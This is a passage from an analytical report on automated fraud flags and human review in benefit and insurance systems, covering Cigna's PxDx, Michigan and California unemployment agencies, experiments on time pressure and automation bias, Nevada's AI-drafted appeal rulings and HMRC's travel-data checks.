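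Crooks and Liars (2023) reported that Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Ayesha Smiley and others sued Cigna in July 2023. Kisting-Leung's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. The plaintiffs allege that PxDx was a scheme to deny payments automatically and violated a California competition law. The article attributes the 1.2-second figure to ProPublica, so it does not provide a second measurement.

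### Comparison with benefit agencies

The visa service gave its officers the most time for applications its tool rated as risky, while Cigna gave its doctors almost no time for claims its computer had flagged. A benefit agency could do either, so knowing that it uses risk scores is little help in judging how carefully it reviews people with high scores.

The 1.2-second figure for Cigna's doctors is a poor guide to review times for benefit flags, because the doctors could deny a claim without asking anyone for evidence. An officer who checks a benefit flag properly may need to contact an employer and wait for a reply. In Australia, one task had a reported 2-minute standard, but a whole case could still take about two hours. Visa targets are also a poor guide, because visa officers usually decide from documents the applicant has already submitted, and a sound decision on a simple visit application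 may take only a few minutes.

Some benefit agencies had incentives like Cigna's. Robodebt's planners, for example, counted on savings that would have shrunk if staff had checked every case properly. But an insurer that must have a doctor's signature has a reason to keep a reviewer who does almost nothing, whereas Michigan's agency made most of its fraud findings without a reviewer.

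## Fraud flags and claim backlogs at US unemployment agencies, 2020–2023

When businesses closed in March 2020, US unemployment agencies received far more claims than their staff could check. Michigan switched off most of its fraud filters to pay people faster. California later stopped payments on 1.1 million flagged claims, and more than 600,000 of the affected workers turned out to have legitimate claims. A backlog can thus prevent timely human review, whether an agency pays claims in bulk before anyone checks them or freezes them in bulk and leaves people without money because nobody has time to check.

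### A surge of claims and weaker identity checks

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body, found that states' claims sometimes doubled or tripled almost overnight. The rise was much steeper in Michigan, where new claims peaked at more than 388,000 in one week, compared with about 5,000 before the pandemic, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020).

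The agency started with about 650 staff. If all of them had spent six hours a day for five days on only the peak week's claims, they would have had about 3 minutes per claim. By November 2020, nearly 3,000 people were helping claimants, and on the same assumptions they would have had about 14 minutes per claim. Many of them answered phones, so the real average was lower. But most claims did not need a close check, and the averages don't show how long anyone spent on a flag.

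The larger workforce included more than 1,800 contractors, and the agency had trouble training and supervising so many new people at once. Some of them gathered facts and resolved simple eligibility questions. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity (2020), the agency's parent department, concluded that hiring them had probably added to the risk of fraud.

The federal CARES Act of March 2020 created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a programme for people who did not qualify for ordinary benefits, such as the self-employed. Applicants certified their own eligibility, and many had no employer who could contradict them. States had to backdate claims to the day applicants said their income had stopped, and the federal government added $600 a week until late July. Criminal groups took advantage by filing claims in other people's names.

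### Federal deadlines and political pressure

The U.S. Department of Labor measures how quickly states pay claims. A state should make at least 87 percent of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first week it has to pay for, or within 21 days if it has no unpaid waiting week. It should also decide at least 80 percent of eligibility questions, such as whether a claimant quit or was laid off, within 21 days of detecting them. This second deadline includes any time spent waiting for the claimant or employer to reply.

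This kind of deadline can discourage an agency from clearing a backlog, because its timeliness score covers only the decisions it issues. If an agency decides 1,000 cases in a month, 800 of them on time, it scores 80 percent. If it also decides 600 overdue cases, its score falls to 50 percent despite the extra work. The department scores the quality of decisions separately, so the timeliness figures don't measure whether anyone examined the evidence.

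In Michigan, politicians put more pressure on the state unemployment agency than the federal government did. In June 2020, 20 state representatives asked the governor to replace the agency's leaders. They complained that the promised response time, once four to seven days, had grown to as long as four weeks. Yet the agency's director had testified in May that Michigan ranked second among the states in the share of claims resolved and third in the share paid.

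Michigan's Auditor General later concluded that the state's unemployment agency consistently missed federal standards for processing claims, according to Michigan Public's *Report finds UIA ineffective in processing unemployment claims during pandemic* (2023). Both accounts can be true, because a state can process claims faster than most others and still miss a fixed deadline.

### How Michigan stopped flagging claims

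Michigan screens claims with software called Fraud Manager, which looks for warning signs such as anomalies in an address. The state hired the consulting firm Deloitte to establish what had happened to this screening in the spring of 2020. Deloitte's report, published by the department, and the agency's later statements describe several changes:

- In March the agency suspended a hold that had given employers 10 business days to dispute a claim before payment.
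- On March 28 it moved its entire Investigations Division to other work. A limited number of investigators returned on May 22, but the agency did not fully restore the division until January 2021.
- From April 5 to May 19, a programming error allowed the agency to pay some claims before Fraud Manager had screened them.
- From April 13 it removed all but one of Fraud Manager's filters, because of concerns that they flagged too many legitimate claims. The remaining filter looked for suspicious bank routing numbers.

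The concern about the filters was reasonable. A filter that wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claims would produce 100 false flags in a week with 5,000 honest claims, which a few officers could check. In a week with 388,000, it would produce more than 7,700. But switching off a filter also hides the shortage of reviewers, because the claims it would have flagged still go unchecked but no longer appear in a backlog that an auditor can count.

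The director, Steve Gray, was the law professor who had criticised MiDAS, the agency's computer system, in 2015. He said the changes helped "get money out the door faster". According to The Washington Times (2023), auditors obtained emails in which the agency's director at the time urged staff "not to find fraud against claimants" and told them not to question people who said they had been self-employed. More time per claim would not have helped a reviewer who followed these instructions. In 2020 the director was asking for the same reluctance to find fraud that the agency's contractor, before MiDAS, had treated as a reason to automate.

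In its reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) cites an outside estimate that $2.7 to $2.8 billion went to likely impostors on claims filed between March and October 2020. The agency also states that more than 99.54 percent of impostor fraud occurred in the pandemic's first 90 days, but that percentage is doubtful. The agency also puts likely impostor fraud at 0.46 percent of the benefits it paid in the year from October 2020. The two percentages measure different things yet add up to 100, which suggests that someone mistakenly calculated one by subtracting the other from 100.

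Bridge Michigan reported that a state audit published in January 2023 produced a much larger estimate, $10.2 billion paid to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. That is about a quarter of the $39.9 billion the agency paid between March 2020 and June 2022, according to WXYZ's *'Not effective': Audit criticizes Michigan Unemployment Agency operations during pandemic*. The estimate includes people whose eligibility was still uncertain and claims that no one may have reviewed, so it is not an error rate for human reviewers.

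Julia Dale, by then the director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, said the audit of its claims processing ignored fixes she had made. In its public response, *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the agency added that lawmakers from both parties had urged it to rush money to people.

### The 640,000 claims Michigan froze

In May 2020 the agency stopped payment on 640,000 claims because it had difficulty verifying the claimants' identities. About 340,000 of these claimants had already received money, and the other 300,000 had not.

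The department said that clearing these claims would have taken at least 12 months at the usual pace of manual checks. That is a rate of at most about 53,000 claims a month. If the federal 21-day standard applied to all of them, staff would have had to work about 14 times as fast to decide 80 percent on time.

The frozen claims exposed honest people to weeks without income. As a remedy, the agency made the check easier to pass by letting people verify their identities by phone until July 28, after which it again required supporting documents. The department acknowledged that the easier check had increased the risk of fraudulent payments.

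Bridge Michigan's *June 12*, a 2020 news update, describes Meyette, one of the honest claimants. The agency had held his payments since mid-May, and he called it 225 times on June 1 alone. When he finally reached a representative who confirmed that the agency had his documents, she released his account within three minutes.

This is one man's recollection and covers only the last step. Three minutes may be enough to compare an identity document with a claim, so the review's speed does not show that the representative was careless. The harm to the man came from waiting about four weeks for someone to do the review.

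### What Michigan counted as manual review

In December 2023 the Auditor General published another report, on how the agency investigated fraud. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, an article from a news site run by a free-market think tank, gives its main figures for January 2020 to December 8, 2022:

| Type of case | Recorded | Outcome by December 8, 2022 |
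|---|---|---|
| Fraud referrals | 300,000 | 99.9% closed after a manual review |
| Fraud investigations | 2.1 million | 72.7% closed, partly through rules in MiDAS |
| Open fraud investigations | about 800,000 | No payments made in nearly 80% |

The last two rows do not match. If the agency closed 72.7 percent of 2.1 million investigations, about 573,000 remained open, not 800,000. The larger number may include investigations that began before 2020 or count several issues on one claim separately. The article does not explain the difference.

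The article does not explain what a manual review involved, how long reviewers spent on each case, or how many referrals they rejected. The closure rate of 99.9 percent does not show how closely anyone examined the cases.

Staff numbers would show how much time investigators had per case only if it were also clear how many investigations the computer closed. Suppose 80 people (a guess) had worked full-time on these cases for the whole period, with six hours of casework a day for 220 days a year. They would have had about an hour for each of the 300,000 referrals if the computer had closed all the investigations, but about 10 minutes per case if they had also closed 1.5 million investigations by hand. The agency had no Investigations Division for almost two months in 2020.

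In the auditors' sample of fraudulent claims, investigators had not tried to identify the person responsible in 70 percent of cases, had not tried to recover money or impose penalties in 96.7 percent, and had not referred 90 percent to law enforcement. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 claims. They describe what happened after the agency recognised a fraud, so they do not show that reviewers wrongly flagged honest people or cleared dishonest ones.

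The agency replied that investigations often reached dead ends when the impostors belonged to international criminal groups. It had sent the data on those claims to federal authorities, who had fewer than 140 criminal investigators nationwide and generally took cases worth more than $250,000. If the agency was right, a longer review in Michigan would often have failed to identify anyone to pursue.

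It is unclear how much harm the open cases did. An honest claimant who had not been paid might have waited months for money. But the agency said it had once identified more than 10,000 attempted fraudulent filings in three days. If most of the open cases were fraudulent too, few real claimants were waiting for a decision.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it had solved, or would solve as soon as possible, every pandemic-era problem the auditors raised, and that more than 80 temporary employees were working on fraud cases. Dale told lawmakers in April 2024 that frequent leadership changes, staff shortages and a faulty computer system had contributed to the failings, according to Michigan Public's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit*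 (2024).

### Matches with new hires

The December 2023 audit also covered new-hire matches, an ordinary kind of automated flag. These matches compare unemployment claimants with employers' reports of new hires. Someone whose name appears in both may have started work without telling the agency, or may have accepted a job that began later or fell through.

The agency acknowledged that nearly half of the new-hire matches from the audit period were still open at the end of 2022, after an average of 316 days. It pointed out that state law gave it three years to decide. It prioritized cases that involved a lot of money, had a reply from the claimant or employer, or were close to the three-year limit.

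Like the Dutch tax office, the agency was rationing its reviews. But its staff sometimes discarded or closed issues "without conducting required investigation or fact finding", according to auditors quoted by Michigan News Source.

The agency disputed part of this. It said that its policy at the time suspended decisions on certain new-hire matches and that staff had discarded two of the cited cases under that policy. The maximum possible overpayments in those two cases were $8 and $538. If the agency's account is right, the two cases are not evidence that staff hurried.

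In other cases, staff had not followed up when claimants or an employer did not reply. The agency said it had since made reasonable attempts to reach them, and that missing replies had influenced some decisions not to find claimants ineligible. Before August 2015, the fraud rules in MiDAS had treated a claimant's failure to reply as fraud. Both approaches allow an agency to close a case without finding out whether the claimant was working.

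State law now requires the agency to have weekly earnings figures before it can find that someone deliberately concealed wages. This rules out fraud findings based on income spreading, but it takes more work per case. The number of flags has also grown. The agency opened 7,782 investigations into unreported pay or work in 2019 and 30,938 in 2023, before the year had ended. It attributed much of the increase to more matches against other databases and better responses from employers. It would have needed about four times as many investigators to keep the time per case unchanged, but it did not say in its reply how many permanent investigators it had.

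### California's 1.1 million stopped claims

Early in the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) also let suspicious claims through by removing a safeguard that would have temporarily suspended payment on claims flagged for identity problems. State Auditor Elaine Howle concluded that EDD removed the safeguard without fully understanding its purpose, according to the Daily Journal's *Negligence and missteps led to benefits fraud, says auditor*. EDD took about four months to automate another important fraud check.

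The California State Auditor (2021) found that the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) had paid about $10.4 billion to claimants whose identities it had not confirmed, and that it had stopped payments on 1.6 million claims because it could not identify the claimants. Some of that money may have gone to honest people, who can also fail identity checks.

In its response to the California State Auditor, EDD said it had introduced the identity verification service ID.me in October 2020 and contracted with Thomson Reuters in December to compare its data with standard measures of fraud. Around the turn of the year, EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million claims flagged as potentially fraudulent. This is a different count from the auditor's 1.6 million, though some claims may appear in both.

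EDD did not warn claimants before freezing their accounts. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises California's legislature, more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims eventually went through EDD's system to unfreeze their accounts, after weeks of missed payments. If each of them had one claim, at least 55 percent of the flags were wrong.

The true share of legitimate claims may have been higher, because some honest people may have found a job and stopped pursuing their claims, missed the messages or been unable to prove who they were. The remaining 500,000 claims were therefore not necessarily all fraudulent. The share is also not an error rate for human reviewers, because the claims were stopped before claimants had a chance to show that the flags were wrong.

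Claimants had to start the process of clearing the flags, as in Robodebt. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes claimants logging in to unfreeze their accounts, but does not say how long staff spent on each one. The mass freeze does not show that EDD's employees reviewed 1.1 million flags in seconds.

Fully checking each claim before stopping payment would have required far more staff. At 30 minutes per claim, 1.1 million claims would take 550,000 hours, or a year's work for about 417 people. This workload helps explain why an agency might stop payments before checking claims, but it does not justify doing so without knowing how often the flags were right. The California State Auditor criticised EDD for not assessing whether its fraud tools worked, and warned that ineffective tools could delay legitimate claimants through unnecessary reviews.

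The errors also added to a much larger backlog. EDD delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers during the pandemic, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). Its public figures understated how many claims it refused. It told the legislature that it had disqualified 705,000 claims, but in the same period it had disqualified 3.4 million under a single section of state law.

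The California State Auditor recommended that EDD review the frozen accounts and release the legitimate ones, and decide before the next recession which fraud checks it could relax. EDD could also have tested the flags on a small random sample before it stopped any payments. Checking 1,000 flagged claims for 30 minutes each would have taken eight or nine people about two weeks, not counting time spent waiting for replies. If more than half of those claims had proved legitimate, EDD would have had good reason to keep paying most claimants while it checked them.

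## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on automated advice

The case histories cannot show whether hurrying makes reviewers accept wrong flags, because no agency in them is known to have given some reviewers more time than others and compared the results.

Experiments on how time pressure affects reliance on automated advice have mostly used short tasks. People with less time generally make more mistakes when they work alone. They often also rely more on a computer's advice, but several experiments found no increase. Extra time has helped people reject wrong advice mainly when they had information that contradicted it.

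### Early research on automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation. According to *Check the box!*, an article about AI in hiring, flight-simulator experiments found less automation bias when participants were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Participants did better if the experimenters told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

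In a 2012 systematic review of automation bias in healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed measuring the bias by counting "negative consultations", in which someone makes a correct judgment, sees wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

These rates depend on how often the system errs. If it is wrong in 10 percent of cases, a rate of 7 percent means that it misled people in most of those cases. If it is wrong in half of all cases, the same rate means that people resisted most of its mistakes.

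The 2012 review also discussed possible causes, including inexperience, trust in the system and mental workload. In theory, time pressure adds to the workload and so increases reliance on the computer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

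Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy even in experiments that don't vary time pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detailed results for the experiment on 27 radiologists that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

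### Less time and lower accuracy

Time limits reduce accuracy if they are short enough to interfere with the task. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews experiments in which people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. In one, participants were right about 60 percent of the time when they saw the images for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 percent of the time with 2 seconds or no limit. People without a limit usually took 5 to 6 seconds. In another, both novices and professional examiners did worse with 2 seconds than with 30.

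Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used a longer task in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants recruited online used if-then rules to choose medicines for fictional aliens. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red when it ran out, but participants could continue.

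Participants who had no computer advice and no countdown took 86 seconds per puzzle and scored 0.66 on average. With a countdown but no advice, they took 44 seconds and scored 0.51. When participants saw a computer's recommendation alongside each puzzle, the countdown reduced their time from 76 to 41 seconds but their average score only from 0.77 to 0.74.

Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among specialists. They asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. Working alone, they missed the true value by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points,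 a difference that was not statistically significant.

Overall accuracy can understate the harm of time pressure because it includes the many cases in which the computer is right and following it quickly does no harm. An agency that looked only at this average might therefore conclude that haste does little harm once a computer assists its staff, even though wrongly flagged claimants depend on what reviewers do when the computer is wrong.

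### Less time and more reliance

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra time helps people reject wrong advice from an AI. They recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They first practised on 15 cases with feedback, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate.

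Participants then judged 36 cases with the AI's prediction on the screen. Each person completed blocks with time limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case, in random order. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so the facts pointed to a different answer. Participants rejected 48 percent of these false predictions with 10 seconds per case and 67 percent with 25.

This is good evidence that time can matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, so each percentage is based on at most 94 answers. The researchers estimated a gain of about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

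Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed. In their second experiment, overreliance among people who saw the recommendation from the start rose from 41 percent without the countdown to 59 percent with it. That comparison involves only about 90 of the 316 participants, because the others received advice in a different way or not at all.

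The increase in overreliance also shows that an average can stay stable while errors increase. The computer gave a wrong or inferior recommendation for 40 percent of the puzzles. Following another 18 percent of these recommendations affects about 7 percent of all puzzles, and for half of them the inferior medicine still earned partial credit. If every recommendation had been either right or completely wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the average more.

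In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7 percent), a pathologist whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. But the countdown did increase the average weight that participants gave the AI's estimate, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. With this increase, a pathologist who first estimated 20 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 percent would give a final answer of 30.8 percent instead of 29.6 percent.

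| Task | Measure of reliance | More time | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student predictions, 25 or 10 seconds | Planted errors accepted | 33% | 52% |
| Alien puzzles, each person with and without a countdown | Wrong or inferior advice followed | 51% | 56% |
| Alien puzzles, separate groups | Wrong or inferior advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| Tumour cells, no limit or 10 seconds | Correct judgments overturned, as a share of all assisted estimates | 7% | 7% |
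| Tumour cells, no limit or 10 seconds | Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The increase in the second row, from Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, was not statistically significant. In that experiment, 159 people worked in four 5-minute blocks, with the countdown on in alternate blocks. After working against the countdown, participants kept working quickly without it, which made the two conditions more alike. If caseworkers behave the same way, dropping a quota may not immediately restore careful review.

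### Experiments in which haste did not increase reliance

Some experiments found that time pressure did not increase reliance. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants had an automated aid that was 85 percent reliable, and they did not depend on it more under high time pressure. They were more accurate without the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it. Earlier screening experiments found that a highly reliable aid could offset the effects of time pressure, but they also used much stricter time limits.

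The order in which people see the case and the advice also matters. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving participants less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because they stuck with their first answer.

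People in a hurry may therefore favour whichever answer comes first. An officer who opens a case already marked as fraud starts with the computer's answer. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, participants under the countdown followed 59 percent of bad recommendations when they saw the advice at the start, but 44 percent when they first had to answer on their own. Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. Dutch benefit reviewers normally did not see the risk score, so they had even less opportunity to defer to it.

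### Time without independent information

The student experiment also shows that extra time does not always help people catch errors. Besides the eight planted errors, participants saw 28 unaltered predictions, seven of which were wrong. They disagreed with only about 10 percent of the 28, whether they had 10 seconds or 25. Even if every disagreement had concerned a wrong prediction, they would have caught only about 40 percent of the AI's own errors. Extra time probably did not help because participants knew little about these cases beyond the information the AI had used.

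In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave participants three facts that the AI lacked, including how many hours a week the student studied. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per case. When the AI was wrong and not very confident, this group was right 61.8 percent of the time, so the extra facts were useful. When the AI was wrong but confident, the group was right only 29.8 percent of the time, usually making the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer.

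Other groups saw the AI's prediction. The following results cover only cases in which it was wrong and had low confidence:

| Group | Time per case | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI prediction | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI prediction, with a note that its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Seeing a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by about 24 percentage points among people with the same amount of time. An extra 7.5 seconds was associated with a gain of only about one point. The warning about low confidence seems to have helped more, although people who saw the warning still did much worse than people who never saw the prediction.

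These results qualify the first experiment. A wrong suggestion can stop people from using useful information they have, and extra time may not correct this. Extra time is even less useful when people lack such information, as Robodebt's officers did when they had only an averaged income.

### Officials and judges

Experiments with public officials have mostly examined influences on reliance other than time pressure. In two studies with citizens and a third with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

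The researchers called this an absence of automation bias, but officials could still often follow wrong advice, provided they followed mistaken experts and mistaken algorithms equally often. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Citizens were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants, tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The researchers did not vary how much time participants had in any of these comparisons.

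In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. This experiment did not test time pressure either. It suggests that officers can correct a mistaken recommendation when their own judgment differs, but may accept it when they share the mistake.

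Field evidence from courts also shows that judges do not always follow automated advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who received recommendations from the PSA, a US tool for assessing defendants before trial, followed them 70 percent of the time. The review cites other studies in which judges frequently overrode recommendations, and one in which some judges did better than the algorithm.

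The 70 percent figure does not show how often the tool changed a judge's mind, because a judge may have reached the same decision independently. It also cannot show whether judges with lighter caseloads departed from the tool more often. Judges have legal authority and may know things about a defendant that the tool does not, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how contract staff under a quota would behave.

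### From short tasks to a day's caseload

Most of these experiments gave people between 10 seconds and about a minute, whereas Robodebt's reported target left an average of about two hours per review. The results therefore can't be scaled up to estimate what percentage of wrong debts an extra hour would prevent. The two settings are better compared by how far the available time falls short of what the task needs. The 60-second countdown nearly halved the time people spent on each alien puzzle, and a quota might do the same to a benefit review.

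A quota also differs from a countdown on each case because an officer who must finish three reviews in a day can spend less time on an easy one and more on a hard one. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases, so people may behave differently under a fixed countdown. The alien puzzles were somewhat closer to casework, because participants tried to finish as many as they could in 20 minutes. But a 20-minute session cannot reproduce fatigue at the end of a shift or the effect of months under a target.

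In one of the studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when they were paid for accuracy. A quota like Robodebt's, by contrast, gives officers a reason to accept advice that lets them close the case.

The most important difference between the experiments and real casework is that the experiments put all the available evidence on the screen. Caseworkers can often get more by phoning an employer, sending a reminder or waiting for documents. Extra time allows more thought in both settings, but in a benefit office it can also produce information that proves a flag wrong. Short experiments may therefore understate what an agency loses when it leaves no time for these steps. They may also overstate the value of time in an office whose rules forbid staff from acting on what they find.

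*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting closer to an office. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side did not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. Staff attorneys check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages. They have about four minutes per case, an estimate based on weekly caseloads and attorney hours.

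In one experiment, 66 law students received training and then 12 real case files each, with a limit of 10 minutes per file. Some students worked alone. The others had an AI assistant that recommended whether each requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages. Students with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some.

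Review could therefore be both faster and better when the tool helped people find the evidence. A benefit officer could benefit similarly if the system showed her the conflicting payroll records instead of only a fraud label. But the assistant could quote only what was already in the file, so she would still have had to call an employer whose records were missing.

Every student had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show what would happen at four minutes per case. The researchers' audit of the court allows a rough comparison. In a sample of 92 requests, they found six with defects serious enough to require rejection, and the court had rejected none of the six. Students working alone rejected the request in 8 of 11 reviews of cases with such defects. The students had up to 10 minutes, but they also had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, so time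 alone may not explain the difference.

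## Faster reviews in newer benefit systems, 2024–2026

The law students who reviewed default judgments were about a quarter faster with an AI assistant. Nevada's unemployment agency expects to save much more time with a Google model that drafts rulings on benefit appeals for a human referee to approve. The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), dropped a check that its temporary staff could not do, and stopped child benefit for nearly 23,800 families, most of whom turned out to be eligible.

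### Nevada's drafted appeal rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing by video and then writes a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported in September 2024 that the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) wanted Google's AI to draft these rulings. The department hoped to clear appeals that had been pending since the height of the pandemic.

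The model uses the hearing transcript and case documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. According to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), it looks up material in the department's database when it writes a draft, which should keep it closer to Nevada's law and earlier rulings. The referee then checks the draft and signs it. The model does not flag fraud, but a referee can approve a wrong draft without examining it, just as a caseworker can approve a wrong fraud flag.

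Officials have given different figures for the time per ruling:

| Date | Referee without AI | AI draft | Referee's check of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | not stated |
| May 2025 | "hours" | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The first figures come from Carl Stanfield, the department's IT administrator, who spoke to The Nevada Independent. The five minutes he cited there covered only the computer's work, but in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), he said the whole process took about five minutes, including the referee's check. The longer estimate for the check, 10 to 30 minutes, comes from a department spokesperson quoted in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. All of these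 figures are officials' estimates, given without logs of actual reviews.

### Whether the savings need a cursory check

If rulings take three hours on average, a referee could spend 30 minutes reviewing each draft and save two and a half hours, or spend an hour and save two. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* would then be overstating the problem in saying the time savings would happen only "if the review is very cursory".

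The critic would be right if referees spend most of the three hours understanding the evidence, because they also need to do that work to check a draft carefully. If a referee spends 150 minutes on the record and 30 minutes writing, a draft can save her at most about half an hour. It can save most of her time if those figures are reversed. The officials' estimates do not separate time spent on the record from time spent writing.

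For the simplest appeals, a check of 10 to 30 minutes saves nothing, since a referee can already finish them in 10.

A check of three to five minutes is more worrying. At a normal speaking pace, an hour's hearing produces about 9,000 words of transcript, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee with five minutes would have to rely on her memory of the hearing, which may be enough if the hearing was recent and simple. She would also know more about the case than most people who review automated flags, because she heard the witnesses. The department could make better use of that knowledge by having her record her decision before she opens the draft, since people in the experiments followed bad advice less often when they answered first.

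State senator Skip Daly doubted that the model would save much time if people still had to review its work, and worried that referees would grow comfortable relying on it. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) quote a former deputy director at the US Department of Labor with a similar concern about staff who only have to tick a box while under pressure to clear a backlog.

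### Safeguards and a delayed launch

The department promised that a referee would sign off on every ruling and that a committee would monitor the system weekly while developers were adjusting it and quarterly after launch. The contract with Google also required the model to make decisions that state workers judged correct in nine out of ten cases.

That standard allows 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If referees caught half of them, 50 people or employers would receive a wrong ruling. Whether this would be worse than the old process depends on how often referees make mistakes on their own, which the contract standard does not measure.

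In the department's tests on old appeals, the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not take information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said the developers had fixed both problems but that teaching the model to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". In March 2026 the launch was still some weeks away, and the expected cost had reached $2.6 million.

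This casts doubt on earlier reports of success. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, claims that the assistant had already cut the time to a decision by up to 75 percent. The figure probably comes from tests or estimates, since the department had not yet put the model into use. Even a 75 percent cut would reduce three hours to 45 minutes, not five minutes. The entry also cites the Department of Justice's timeliness benchmarks as outside proof, although the Department of Labor oversees state unemployment programmes.

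By March 2026 the backlog of appeals had subsided, so the department had worked through most of it without the model. The remaining argument for the project was that it would make ordinary work faster. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already rolled out and says that claimants cannot opt out, but gives no data on how long referees spend on the drafts.

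### The check HMRC dropped

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants who move abroad usually lose it, but many do not report the move. From March to December 2024, HMRC tested a way to find them, which the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes. The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline records and reported those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

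The airline records showed who intended to travel, so someone who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. They also did not include return journeys by ferry or train. HMRC knew that travel data could not prove where someone lived, so experienced officers looked for recent UK wages in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, before HMRC contacted anyone in the pilot.

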